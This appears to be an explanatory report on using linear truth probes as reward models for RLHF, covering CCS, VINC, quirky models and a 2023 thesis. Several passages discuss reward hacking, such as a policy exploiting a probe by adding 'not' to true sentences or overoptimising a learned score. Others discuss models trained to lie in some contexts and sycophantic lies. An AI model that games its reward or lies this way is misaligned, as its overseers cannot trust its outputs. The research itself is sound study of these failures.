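# Truth probes as reward models for fine-tuning language models

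## Reward models, activations and linear probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and estimates how likely the text is to be true. In reinforcement learning, that estimate can serve as a reward. A language model writes answers, the probe scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) fine-tuned a chat model this way, and larger experiments followed in 2025 and 2026. The probe replaces the reward model, which ordinarily stands in for human judgement about which answers are good. Much of what goes right or wrong in these experiments depends on the details of that role, so this section describes it first.

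### Learning a reward from preferences

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers receive higher scores from the reward model.

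To build InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI hired 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The first step used about 13,000 prompts, each with an example answer for the model to imitate. For the second, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

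To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the instruction-tuned language model, removed the final layer (the one that turns the model's last vector into probabilities for the next word) and had the model output a single number instead. Training then minimises this loss over the pairs:

`loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

Here r is the score of a response and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 to the human's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the weights would be more than twice as strong.

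The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. It ranks answers to the same prompt but cannot by itself show whether an answer is good or bad. The ranking is also far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the people who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of people in a held-out group 69.6% of the time.

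An answer can win a comparison because it is true, but also because it is clearer, politer or better organised, and the reward model combines all of these qualities into one score. This is a reason to try truth probes, since preference training raised InstructGPT's truthfulness only slightly.

### From a score to a change in the weights

In the third step the policy receives a prompt x and samples a response y, and the reward model scores it. If the score were the whole reward, training would in time push the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Lambert describes the usual course of this failure, overoptimisation: the score keeps climbing while the quality it stood for peaks and then declines. The standard precaution is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the measure behind it), which charges the policy for moving away from the model it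 started as:

`R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )`

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β sets the price. Take a response with a score of 1.2 that the policy produces eight times as readily as the starting model did. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.21 and the reward 0.99. A single response can earn a small bonus, when the policy has become less likely to produce it, but averaged over the policy's own samples the log-ratio is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models behave identically. (Macijauskas prints the formula with a minus sign between the two probabilities where the ratio belongs. Read literally, that version has no value whenever the policy gives a response a lower probability than the starting model does.)

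The reward then has to change the weights. All the algorithms in common use follow one pattern, which Lambert writes as a product:

`change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(y|x)`

The first factor, the advantage A, is a number measuring how much better than expected the response did. The second is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled response more probable. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

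Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second large network, the value function, to predict the reward from each point in the response. It also clips the update: once a step has made a well-rewarded token, say, 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy sampled it, PPO gives no further push in that direction. Two later methods do without the second network. They sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them with one another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the average of the *other* responses' rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. With four responses the results look like this:

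| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.40 | −1.18 |

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small differences between a probe's scores. If the four rewards were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, GRPO would still give the first response an advantage of 1.41, whereas RLOO would give it 0.013. Under GRPO, a difference of 0.01, which may well be noise, would push the policy almost as hard as the large difference in the table.

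The methods also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert notes that many recent training runs on reasoning tasks, where a program checks the answer, drop the penalty. Experiments that replace the reward model with a probe have more reason to keep it, because a policy can exploit a learned score more easily than a program that checks answers.

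### Activations and the probes that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from other positions in the text and outputs a new vector for each token. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called an activation. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 1,600 activations, each typically containing thousands of numbers.

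Anyone building a probe has to choose which token's activations to use. In models that write from left to right, the activation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire answer. Probes commonly use the last token, as do preference-trained reward models. The alternative is to score every token and average the scores. The choice matters little for a one-line answer. In a long answer with a dozen claims, two of them false, a probe at the last token gives a single score for all twelve.

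The best layer for a probe has to be found by trial. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put separate probes at many depths of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in identifying the object fell almost without reversal, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. That network was trained to separate those objects at its final layer. Language models are not trained to separate true text from false at theirs, so there is no reason to expect the last layer to be best. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws in code, describes the usual practice with language models as placing one probe after each layer.

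The probe itself is very small. For a yes-or-no property it is a logistic regression:

`p = σ(w · h + b)`

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by the corresponding weight in a list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ. For example, suppose the activations have three entries, and the probe has w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1.2. If a true sentence produces h = (0.8, −1.0, 0.5), the products are 1.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Adding these to b gives 1.5, so the probe outputs σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If a false sentence produces h = (0.2, 0.6, −0.1), the sum is −1.4 and the probe outputs about 0.20. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction the activation lies.

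Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give labelled true sentences a high p and labelled false ones a low p. The language model's weights do not change. Alain and Bengio point out that the fitting problem is convex, meaning that the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so two people with the same data and settings should get practically the same probe. Some truth probes use no labels for most of the fitting, and the next section describes how.

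Researchers mostly avoid larger classifiers on purpose, even though they would often fit the data better. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a test in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels, which a probe can predict well only by memorising them. Non-linear probes often did so, while linear probes tended to do much better on the real property than on the random one. So when a linear probe succeeds, it is more probably because the language model's activations encode the property than because the probe memorised the labels.

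Belinkov's main warning is that, even then, a good score shows that the activations and the property are correlated in the probe's dataset, but not that the model uses the property or that the probe has found the property itself rather than something correlated with it. The second problem is more serious when the probe is used as a reward. If the true sentences in the training data happened to be plainer in style than the false ones, w may point partly towards plain style, in which case a policy trained on the probe's score will become plainer.

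### How good is a probe?

The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn true item scores above a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. If three true sentences score 0.82, 0.70 and 0.40, and two false ones score 0.55 and 0.20, the true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

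AUROC does not measure calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it scores around 0.8 are true. If the five scores above were replaced, in order from highest to lowest, with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the AUROC would still be 0.83 because the ranking is unchanged, but the probe would rate every item as nearly certain to be true when two of the five are false. Bad calibration does little harm when training only compares answers to the same prompt, but it does real harm when the reward has a threshold, or when the policy may decline to answer and the designer has to set a score for declining.

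A probe with a high AUROC can also fail as a reward. Suppose a probe has learned only to tell easy questions from hard ones, and it scores ten sampled answers to one question of each kind. Nine of the answers to the easy question are true, and the probe scores all ten at 0.8. Only one of the answers to the hard question is true, and the probe scores all ten at 0.3. Its AUROC over the twenty pooled answers is 0.90, but it is useless as a reward for GRPO or RLOO because the scores within each group are equal, which makes every advantage zero. A probe intended as a reward therefore needs to be tested on competing answers to the same question.

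### Putting the probe in the reward model's place

A standard reward model and a probe are nearly the same object. According to Lambert, the usual reward model is a language model with a small linear layer that reads the last token's activation after the final layer and outputs a score. This score is a weighted sum, like the probe's w · h + b. The two differ in how they are trained. Preference training adjusts the linear layer and the language model beneath it together, including all 6 billion weights in InstructGPT's reward model, until the score predicts people's choices. With a probe reward, the language model underneath stays frozen, and only w and b, a few thousand numbers, are fitted to tell true from false. The rest of the fine-tuning procedure (the sampling, the KL penalty and the policy update) can stay the same.

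The designer still has to decide whether to use the probability p or the raw sum before the sigmoid as the reward. The raw sum has no upper limit, but p levels off near 1. When the raw sum rises from 3 to 6, p rises only from 0.95 to 0.998, so a policy rewarded with p gains little by pushing an already confident score higher.

In either case, the policy receives the reward as a plain number. If the probe returns 0.82 for a sampled response, that score is used to compute the advantage, which multiplies the gradient of the policy's own log-probabilities. The probe's formula is simple enough that one could easily calculate which change in an activation would raise its output, but the reinforcement learning described above does not use this information, because no gradient flows from the probe into the policy. Training can therefore favour a trick that fools the probe only after the policy has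 produced an example of it by chance, which makes such tricks slower to find but not impossible.

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and blocked all gradients from probe to network, so that measuring the network would not change it. A probe reward also blocks these gradients, but uses the probe's output to train the policy. If the probe reads a frozen model's activations, the policy can affect its reward only through the text it writes. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, each update also shifts those activations, so the same text may receive a different score.

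### Truth, honesty and correctness

The probe's labels determine what p is the probability *of*, and researchers have used at least three kinds of labels.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An AI system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that is honest and also "undeluded", meaning that it has only true beliefs, is truthful. But an honest system can still make false statements if its beliefs are false. For example, if a model has picked up from the internet the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and represents this internally as a fact, it is honest but wrong when it repeats the claim. Evans and colleagues also warn that if only honesty is rewarded, a system that benefits from making a false statement can pass the honesty check by coming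 to believe it.

Here, a model is honest when its statements match what it internally represents as true. This definition doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs, which is disputed. Honesty in this sense is still hard to measure from the outside. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer the beliefs of a black box, so they measured InstructGPT's truthfulness instead. Probes are used to examine the model's internal representations directly. Macijauskas suspects that current methods mostly recover what people would *take* to be the model's beliefs, which on a subjective question might be only the most common opinion online.

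Task correctness is narrower than either. An answer is correct if it matches an answer key or passes a program's check. Lambert describes reward models that learn from such labels, with 1 for a solution that reaches the right result and 0 for one that does not. A solution that reaches the right number despite mistakes along the way still gets a 1. Correctness also applies to outputs that are neither true nor false, such as code that passes its tests.

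Truthfulness, honesty and correctness often coincide on simple factual questions. If a model represents Paris as the capital of France and answers "Paris", it is truthful, honest and correct, so a probe trained only on such examples could be tracking any of the three. They differ on common misconceptions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and instructions to lie, so these cases are the informative tests. A probe on the frozen model's activations can at best measure what that model represents as true. A policy trained on the probe's score learns to write statements that the frozen model represents as true, and these may drift from the policy's own internal representations without lowering its reward.

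Published work does not always distinguish these terms. Macijauskas uses "honesty" and "truthfulness" interchangeably, in quotation marks, for a model's ability to answer questions accurately on selected yes-or-no datasets, which is task correctness in this report's terminology.

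## Reading truth from activations: methods and doubts since 2021

A language model can represent one thing as true and write another. It may repeat a popular misconception because its training text does. After training on human ratings, it may also give an answer that raters like but cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the task of finding out what the model represents as true. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on the problem, describes the goal as a reliable way to extract what a capable system must know, even if the system has an incentive to conceal it. Such a method would also provide a feedback signal for training systems that outperform people, and using a truth probe as a reward is an attempt to provide that signal.

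One of the earliest truth probes was trained without labels to avoid two problems with the obvious approach, which is to fit a linear probe to statements that people have labelled true or false. Such a probe may reproduce the labellers' mistakes, and questions that nobody can answer have no labels.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that uses logical consistency instead of labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to a clear-cut question, so a probe that tracks truth must give them opposite scores. CCS searches for a direction in the activations with this property.

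CCS starts from contrast pairs. For each question, the researchers write out both answers ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"), feed both texts to a frozen model and record the activation at the last token. The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", regardless of which answer is true. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that, along some direction, the mammal question has the values 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", while the question "Are cats reptiles?" has 3 and −3. The averages are 4 for "Yes" and −4 for "No". After the subtraction, the mammal question has the values 1 and −1 and the reptile question has −1 and 1, so both true answers have the value 1 and both false answers have −1.

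The probe is the usual σ(w · h + b), applied to the normalised activations. If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, fitting minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

`consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²`

`confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²`

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It does not work alone, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also has zero loss. The confidence loss rules out that probe, since it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence loss does not work alone either, because a probe that outputs 0 for every text would minimize it.

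| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, two estimates of the probability of "yes". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85. Swapping the two values gives 0.15, and therefore the opposite answer, but leaves the loss unchanged. Because of this sign ambiguity, minimizing the CCS loss can find a line through the activations but can't determine which end of it represents true.

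Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model and fitting a probe with labels. Its accuracy was 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that processes text strictly from left to right, as chat models do.

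In a smaller test that came closer to the original problem, the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model, since the prefix did not mislead most of the others.

Burns and colleagues chose the sign of the CCS probe by taking whichever orientation scored better on the test set, so its reported accuracy could never fall below 50%. A reward model needs the correct sign, because a probe with the wrong one would train the policy to write falsehoods. A few labelled examples are enough to fix the orientation. Logic can also help, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so a correctly oriented probe should classify conjunctions as false more often than their parts. Bashkansky, Loughridge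 and Tang used conjunctions in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### An eigenvector instead of a search

CCS fits its probe by gradient descent from random starting weights, so the resulting probe can vary between runs. Burns and colleagues ran each fit ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere worked on a method whose solution can be computed directly.

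They began from a simpler technique that Burns and colleagues had also tried. It subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and takes the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Nothing about this seems to involve truth, but a standard identity supplies the link:

`Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)`

Searching for high variance in the differences between statements' scores and their negations' scores favours directions along which the two move in opposite ways. For example, if four statements score 1, −1, 1 and −1 along a direction and their negations score −1, 1, −1 and 1, each set has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1, so the differences have a variance of 4. Along a direction that tracks only the topic, each negation scores the same as its statement, so the differences have no variance.

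The new method, VINC, is named after its three ingredients: variance, invariance and negative covariance. It rewards directions along which statements spread out and negations oppose them, and penalises directions along which paraphrases of the same statement get different scores. A version called VINC-S adds a term for labelled examples. Each ingredient is a matrix, and the method adds them with chosen weights k:

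`maximise wᵀAw with |w| = 1, where A = k₁·A_variance + k₂·A_invariance + k₃·A_negation + k₄·A_labels`

Setting the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero gives Aw = λw, so every candidate w is an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only rescales. Its score is the scaling factor λ, and the best w is the eigenvector with the largest λ. Since −w satisfies the same equation, choosing between them still requires labels.

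The team tested VINC-S on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which had been fine-tuned to answer wrongly in some contexts. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings, compared with 0.611 for the plain principal-component method and 0.63 for a difference-in-means probe, which points from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. The negation term, which expresses the logical idea behind CCS, even lowered the average scores. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

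VINC is mathematically tidier than CCS, but the results give little reason to prefer it to a supervised probe. If the designer needs labels anyway to tell which end of the direction means "true", the difference between the average activations for true and false statements works almost as well. The labels need to cover only questions that people can answer, provided the probe also works on harder ones.

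### Other features that meet the conditions

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can meet this condition too. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the CCS loss is zero, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

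The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express such a rule, or that fitting would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also ran experiments. They wrote prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, unsupervised probes did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Principal components and clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead. So did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their starting weights.

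Random words at the end of a review are artificial. A more realistic experiment inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. One text in each contrast pair agrees with Alice and the other does not, so agreement with Alice meets the CCS conditions as well as truth does. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This prompt made her opinion especially prominent by describing her as an expert whom everyone copies, and with an instruction-tuned model the effect was as clear only after the prompt repeated her view several times. But in another experiment the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion on the relevant examples. A policy trained on such a probe would be rewarded for agreeing with whatever opinion the prompt contains.

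One response, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes, is to normalise activations cluster by cluster, so that a prominent distraction is removed before the probe is fitted. This should help with distractions such as the word "banana". Farquhar and colleagues also raise a deeper worry, that a probe may find the model's simulation of what somebody else knows, and it is less clear how normalisation would help with that. A well-informed person's opinions are also consistent under negation, and they match the truth on every question the person gets right. Telling the two apart therefore requires questions that the person gets wrong and to which somebody knows the correct answers.

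Researchers still use CCS, though not always to detect truth. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied it to 16 models with pairs of harmful and safe sentences to measure how well the models separate harm from safety. The loss function is unchanged from 2022, and what the direction represents depends on the data.

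A separate objection is that a probe may score well even without being fitted. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger (2023) found that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC once someone picks their sign. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common. An accuracy of 65% or 70% is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a direction that represents truth, and researchers should compare a probe with random directions before using it as a reward.

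### Truthful in one context, untruthful in another

The quirky models test the original problem most directly, because their makers know when the output is false. Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets and made 96 models by fine-tuning eight base models on each. A model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error if "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

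The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured how much of the gap the probes closed between a floor (a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels) and a ceiling (a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's contexts). Logistic regression on contrast pairs closed 89% of the gap. In a harder version, they fitted the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the same method closed 75% of the gap, reaching nearly 0.8. This suggests that labels on easy questions can produce useful reward scores on hard ones, even where the model's own answers are false.

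CCS closed 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy examples. Its appeal is that it needs no labels, so it can also learn from hard and untrustworthy examples. But when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on all the examples, it closed only 15%.

Probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but probes in later layers became unpredictable. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer whose AUROC on familiar data, measured from 0.5, is within 5% of the best. If the best layer scores 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88. A preference-trained reward model reads the final layer, so a designer who simply swaps a probe into its place would be reading too late in the network.

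Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why such a probe can go wrong. The paper uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always identical with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted only on ally prompts might track either one, however much ally data it is fitted on. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

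The game is a toy setting, and the bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may only have read a retained copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. But the ambiguity is general. Mallen and colleagues noted it in the quirky models, where every training example came from a context in which the model told the truth. The two studies also agree on depth, since ally-fitted probes reached 1.000 at earlier layers too in the models that Jayabahu plotted. When a probe is used as a reward, the remedy is to include training examples in which the expected answer is false, such as when a user wants to hear a myth confirmed or a prompt asks for a lie.

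Jayabahu also warns about refitting probes. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt and fitted a new ally probe for each. The probes' AUROC on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted only once on another variant, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Anyone who refits a probe during reinforcement learning to keep up with a changing policy risks mistaking changes in the probe for changes in the model.

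### Negation and wording

The best-known failure of supervised truth probes involves negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers Azaria and Mitchell had trained on ordinary statements failed on the same statements with a "not" in them. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark suspected that the probes had found only a correlate of truth, a problem Belinkov warns of.

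Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined how truth probes handle negation across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, these probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would behave this way, because it would score "Paris is not in France" as true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well.

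This partly reconciles the sceptics with Marks and Tegmark, who reported that their probes transferred between quite different sets of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later supported one of those results by training a classifier on the wording of the sentences alone. Trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish-English translations, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.49, no better than guessing. The published truth probes had reached 0.97 on the same transfer, so surface wording cannot explain their success.

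Accuracy on held-out sentences of the same kind as the training sentences is a poor guide to choosing a probe as a reward model. A probe at layer 4 would have had nearly perfect accuracy, but a policy trained against it could have earned high rewards for false sentences by adding "not" to true ones.

### One direction or many

Researchers still disagree about whether a single truth direction works for all subjects. *Rift* (2026) tested a lie probe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports that the probe, when fitted on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.000 every time. The experiment varied only the topic, so it did not test transfer to other formats.

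In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements that were true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or by common ethical standards. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one of these kinds of truth worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. The model answered science and mathematics questions, first by itself and then after a user who claimed expertise had stated an answer, and the researchers collected the cases in which it switched to the user's view. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely above guessing.

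This failure matters more for a reward than the successes do, because training on human preferences tends to encourage agreement with the user. A truth reward should above all penalise sycophantic lies, but a probe fitted on plain facts would barely detect them. Turning a base model into a chat model seems to make these lies even harder to detect. Probes fitted on four of the five kinds of statement detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. Reading the reward from a base model might therefore work better, although 0.74 is still weak.

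Ying and colleagues also fitted one probe on all the kinds of data, including the sycophantic lies, and it did well on each. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that probes trained on narrow data often miss the general one. This result counters the claim that no general direction exists, but, as they acknowledge, it gives less assurance about kinds of lies missing from the training data. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes fitted on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets made transfer robust.

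Part of the earlier disagreement came from how researchers compared probes. Several had found that truth probes for different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, and took this as evidence of separate notions of truth. But cosine similarity doesn't account for activations varying much more along some directions than others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they seem almost opposed. Yet if the activations have a variance of 1 in the first entry and 0.0001 in the second, the probes rank texts almost identically. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by these variances, which raises the similarity in this example to 0.995. In their data, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. A designer can use the weighted similarity to check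 whether a probe suits a new kind of text, but must first fit a second probe to labelled examples of that text.

Truth probes can also fail on harder versions of the task they were fitted on. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using claims about how many of several listed cities are in a given country. A probe fitted on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five scored 0.82. In arithmetic, probes fitted on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Truth probes thus look most dependable for facts that a model can recall, and a reward for multi-step reasoning would need some other check. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, but probes fitted without the question often did badly when it was added. A probe reward should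 therefore present the policy's answers in exactly the format used to fit the probe.

Changes of style may be less of a problem. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes mostly still worked after a change of register (how formal or technical the language is), but not after negation or a move to a different collection of texts. The same paper cites Obeso and colleagues (2026), who found that probes fitted on long answers also work on short ones, but not the reverse. Most of the probes above were fitted on single sentences or one-word answers, whereas a chat model in training writes paragraphs.

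## A reward model built on a truth probe (2023)

In his master's thesis, finished in August 2023, Macijauskas had the policy reply with a single word to avoid the difficulty of scoring long answers. The thesis started from the premise that RLHF does little for truthfulness. He originally planned to reward the policy with an unsupervised probe, so that training would need neither human preferences nor many labels, but this failed. A probe fitted on 10,000 labelled examples did work, and it raised the accuracy of two chat models on one task by about 20 points. The source of the improvement is less clear.

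### From an answer to a reward

The reward model consists of a frozen language model and a linear probe. The frozen model is UnifiedQA-v2, which Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi built by training T5, a general text-to-text model, on 20 question-answering datasets (*UnifiedQA-v2*, 2022). Macijauskas chose it because Burns and colleagues got their best results with its predecessor. He used the version with about 3 billion parameters to save memory. The model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. He took the activations from the decoder because probes did better there on five of the six datasets he could compare.

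The policy's task came from QNLI, a dataset that Wang, Singh and colleagues created for *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tests. They took questions that people had written about Wikipedia paragraphs for an earlier dataset, SQuAD, and paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph. The task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For example, *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) reprints a SQuAD question about a turbine that Nikola Tesla demonstrated in 1906: "At what speed did the turbine operate?" The correct QNLI response would be "Yes" for the sentence that gives the speed as 16,000 rpm and "No" for a sentence about the guests at the demonstration.

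The training program turns the policy's response into a reward in five steps:

1. The policy reads the sentence and the question and writes "Yes" or "No".
2. The program adds this response to the prompt and puts the whole text into a template that asks whether the text is truthful.
3. It makes two copies of the result, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". These are the contrast pair.
4. The frozen model processes both copies, and the program records the last token's activation in each, at a layer chosen in advance. Call these emb⁺ for the "yes" copy and emb⁻ for the "no" copy.
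5. The probe computes the reward from the difference between the two activations.

`reward = σ(w · (emb⁺ − emb⁻))`

The text now contains one answer nested inside another. The policy generates the inner answer, which indicates whether the sentence answers the question about the turbine. The program supplies the outer answer, which indicates whether the inner text is true.

Suppose the policy answers "Yes" to the turbine question and the activations are the three-entry vectors emb⁺ = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and emb⁻ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). Their difference is (0.8, −0.6, 0.2). If the probe's weights are w = (1.0, −0.5, 1.5), the three products are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.4, so the reward is σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. If the policy had answered "No", the inner text would be false and a good probe would give a negative sum, such as −2.0, for a reward of about 0.12.

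The subtraction cancels anything that shifts both activations by the same amount. If a formal tone moves emb⁺ and emb⁻ equally far in some direction, it doesn't affect the reward, whatever weight the probe gives that direction. A probe that reads a single activation lacks this protection. Even with the subtraction, a feature of the text can still change the reward if it affects the "yes" copy more than the "no" copy.

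### Making true and false statements from labelled data

To fit the probe, Macijauskas needed statements labelled true or false, but the available datasets contained questions with correct answers. He rewrote each item as a statement, randomly using the wrong answer half of the time. For example, a film review labelled positive in the IMDB dataset becomes a true text when followed by "This movie review is positive" and a false one when followed by "This movie review is negative". Because the program chooses which answer to insert, the truth labels require no human work beyond the original labelling of the reviews.

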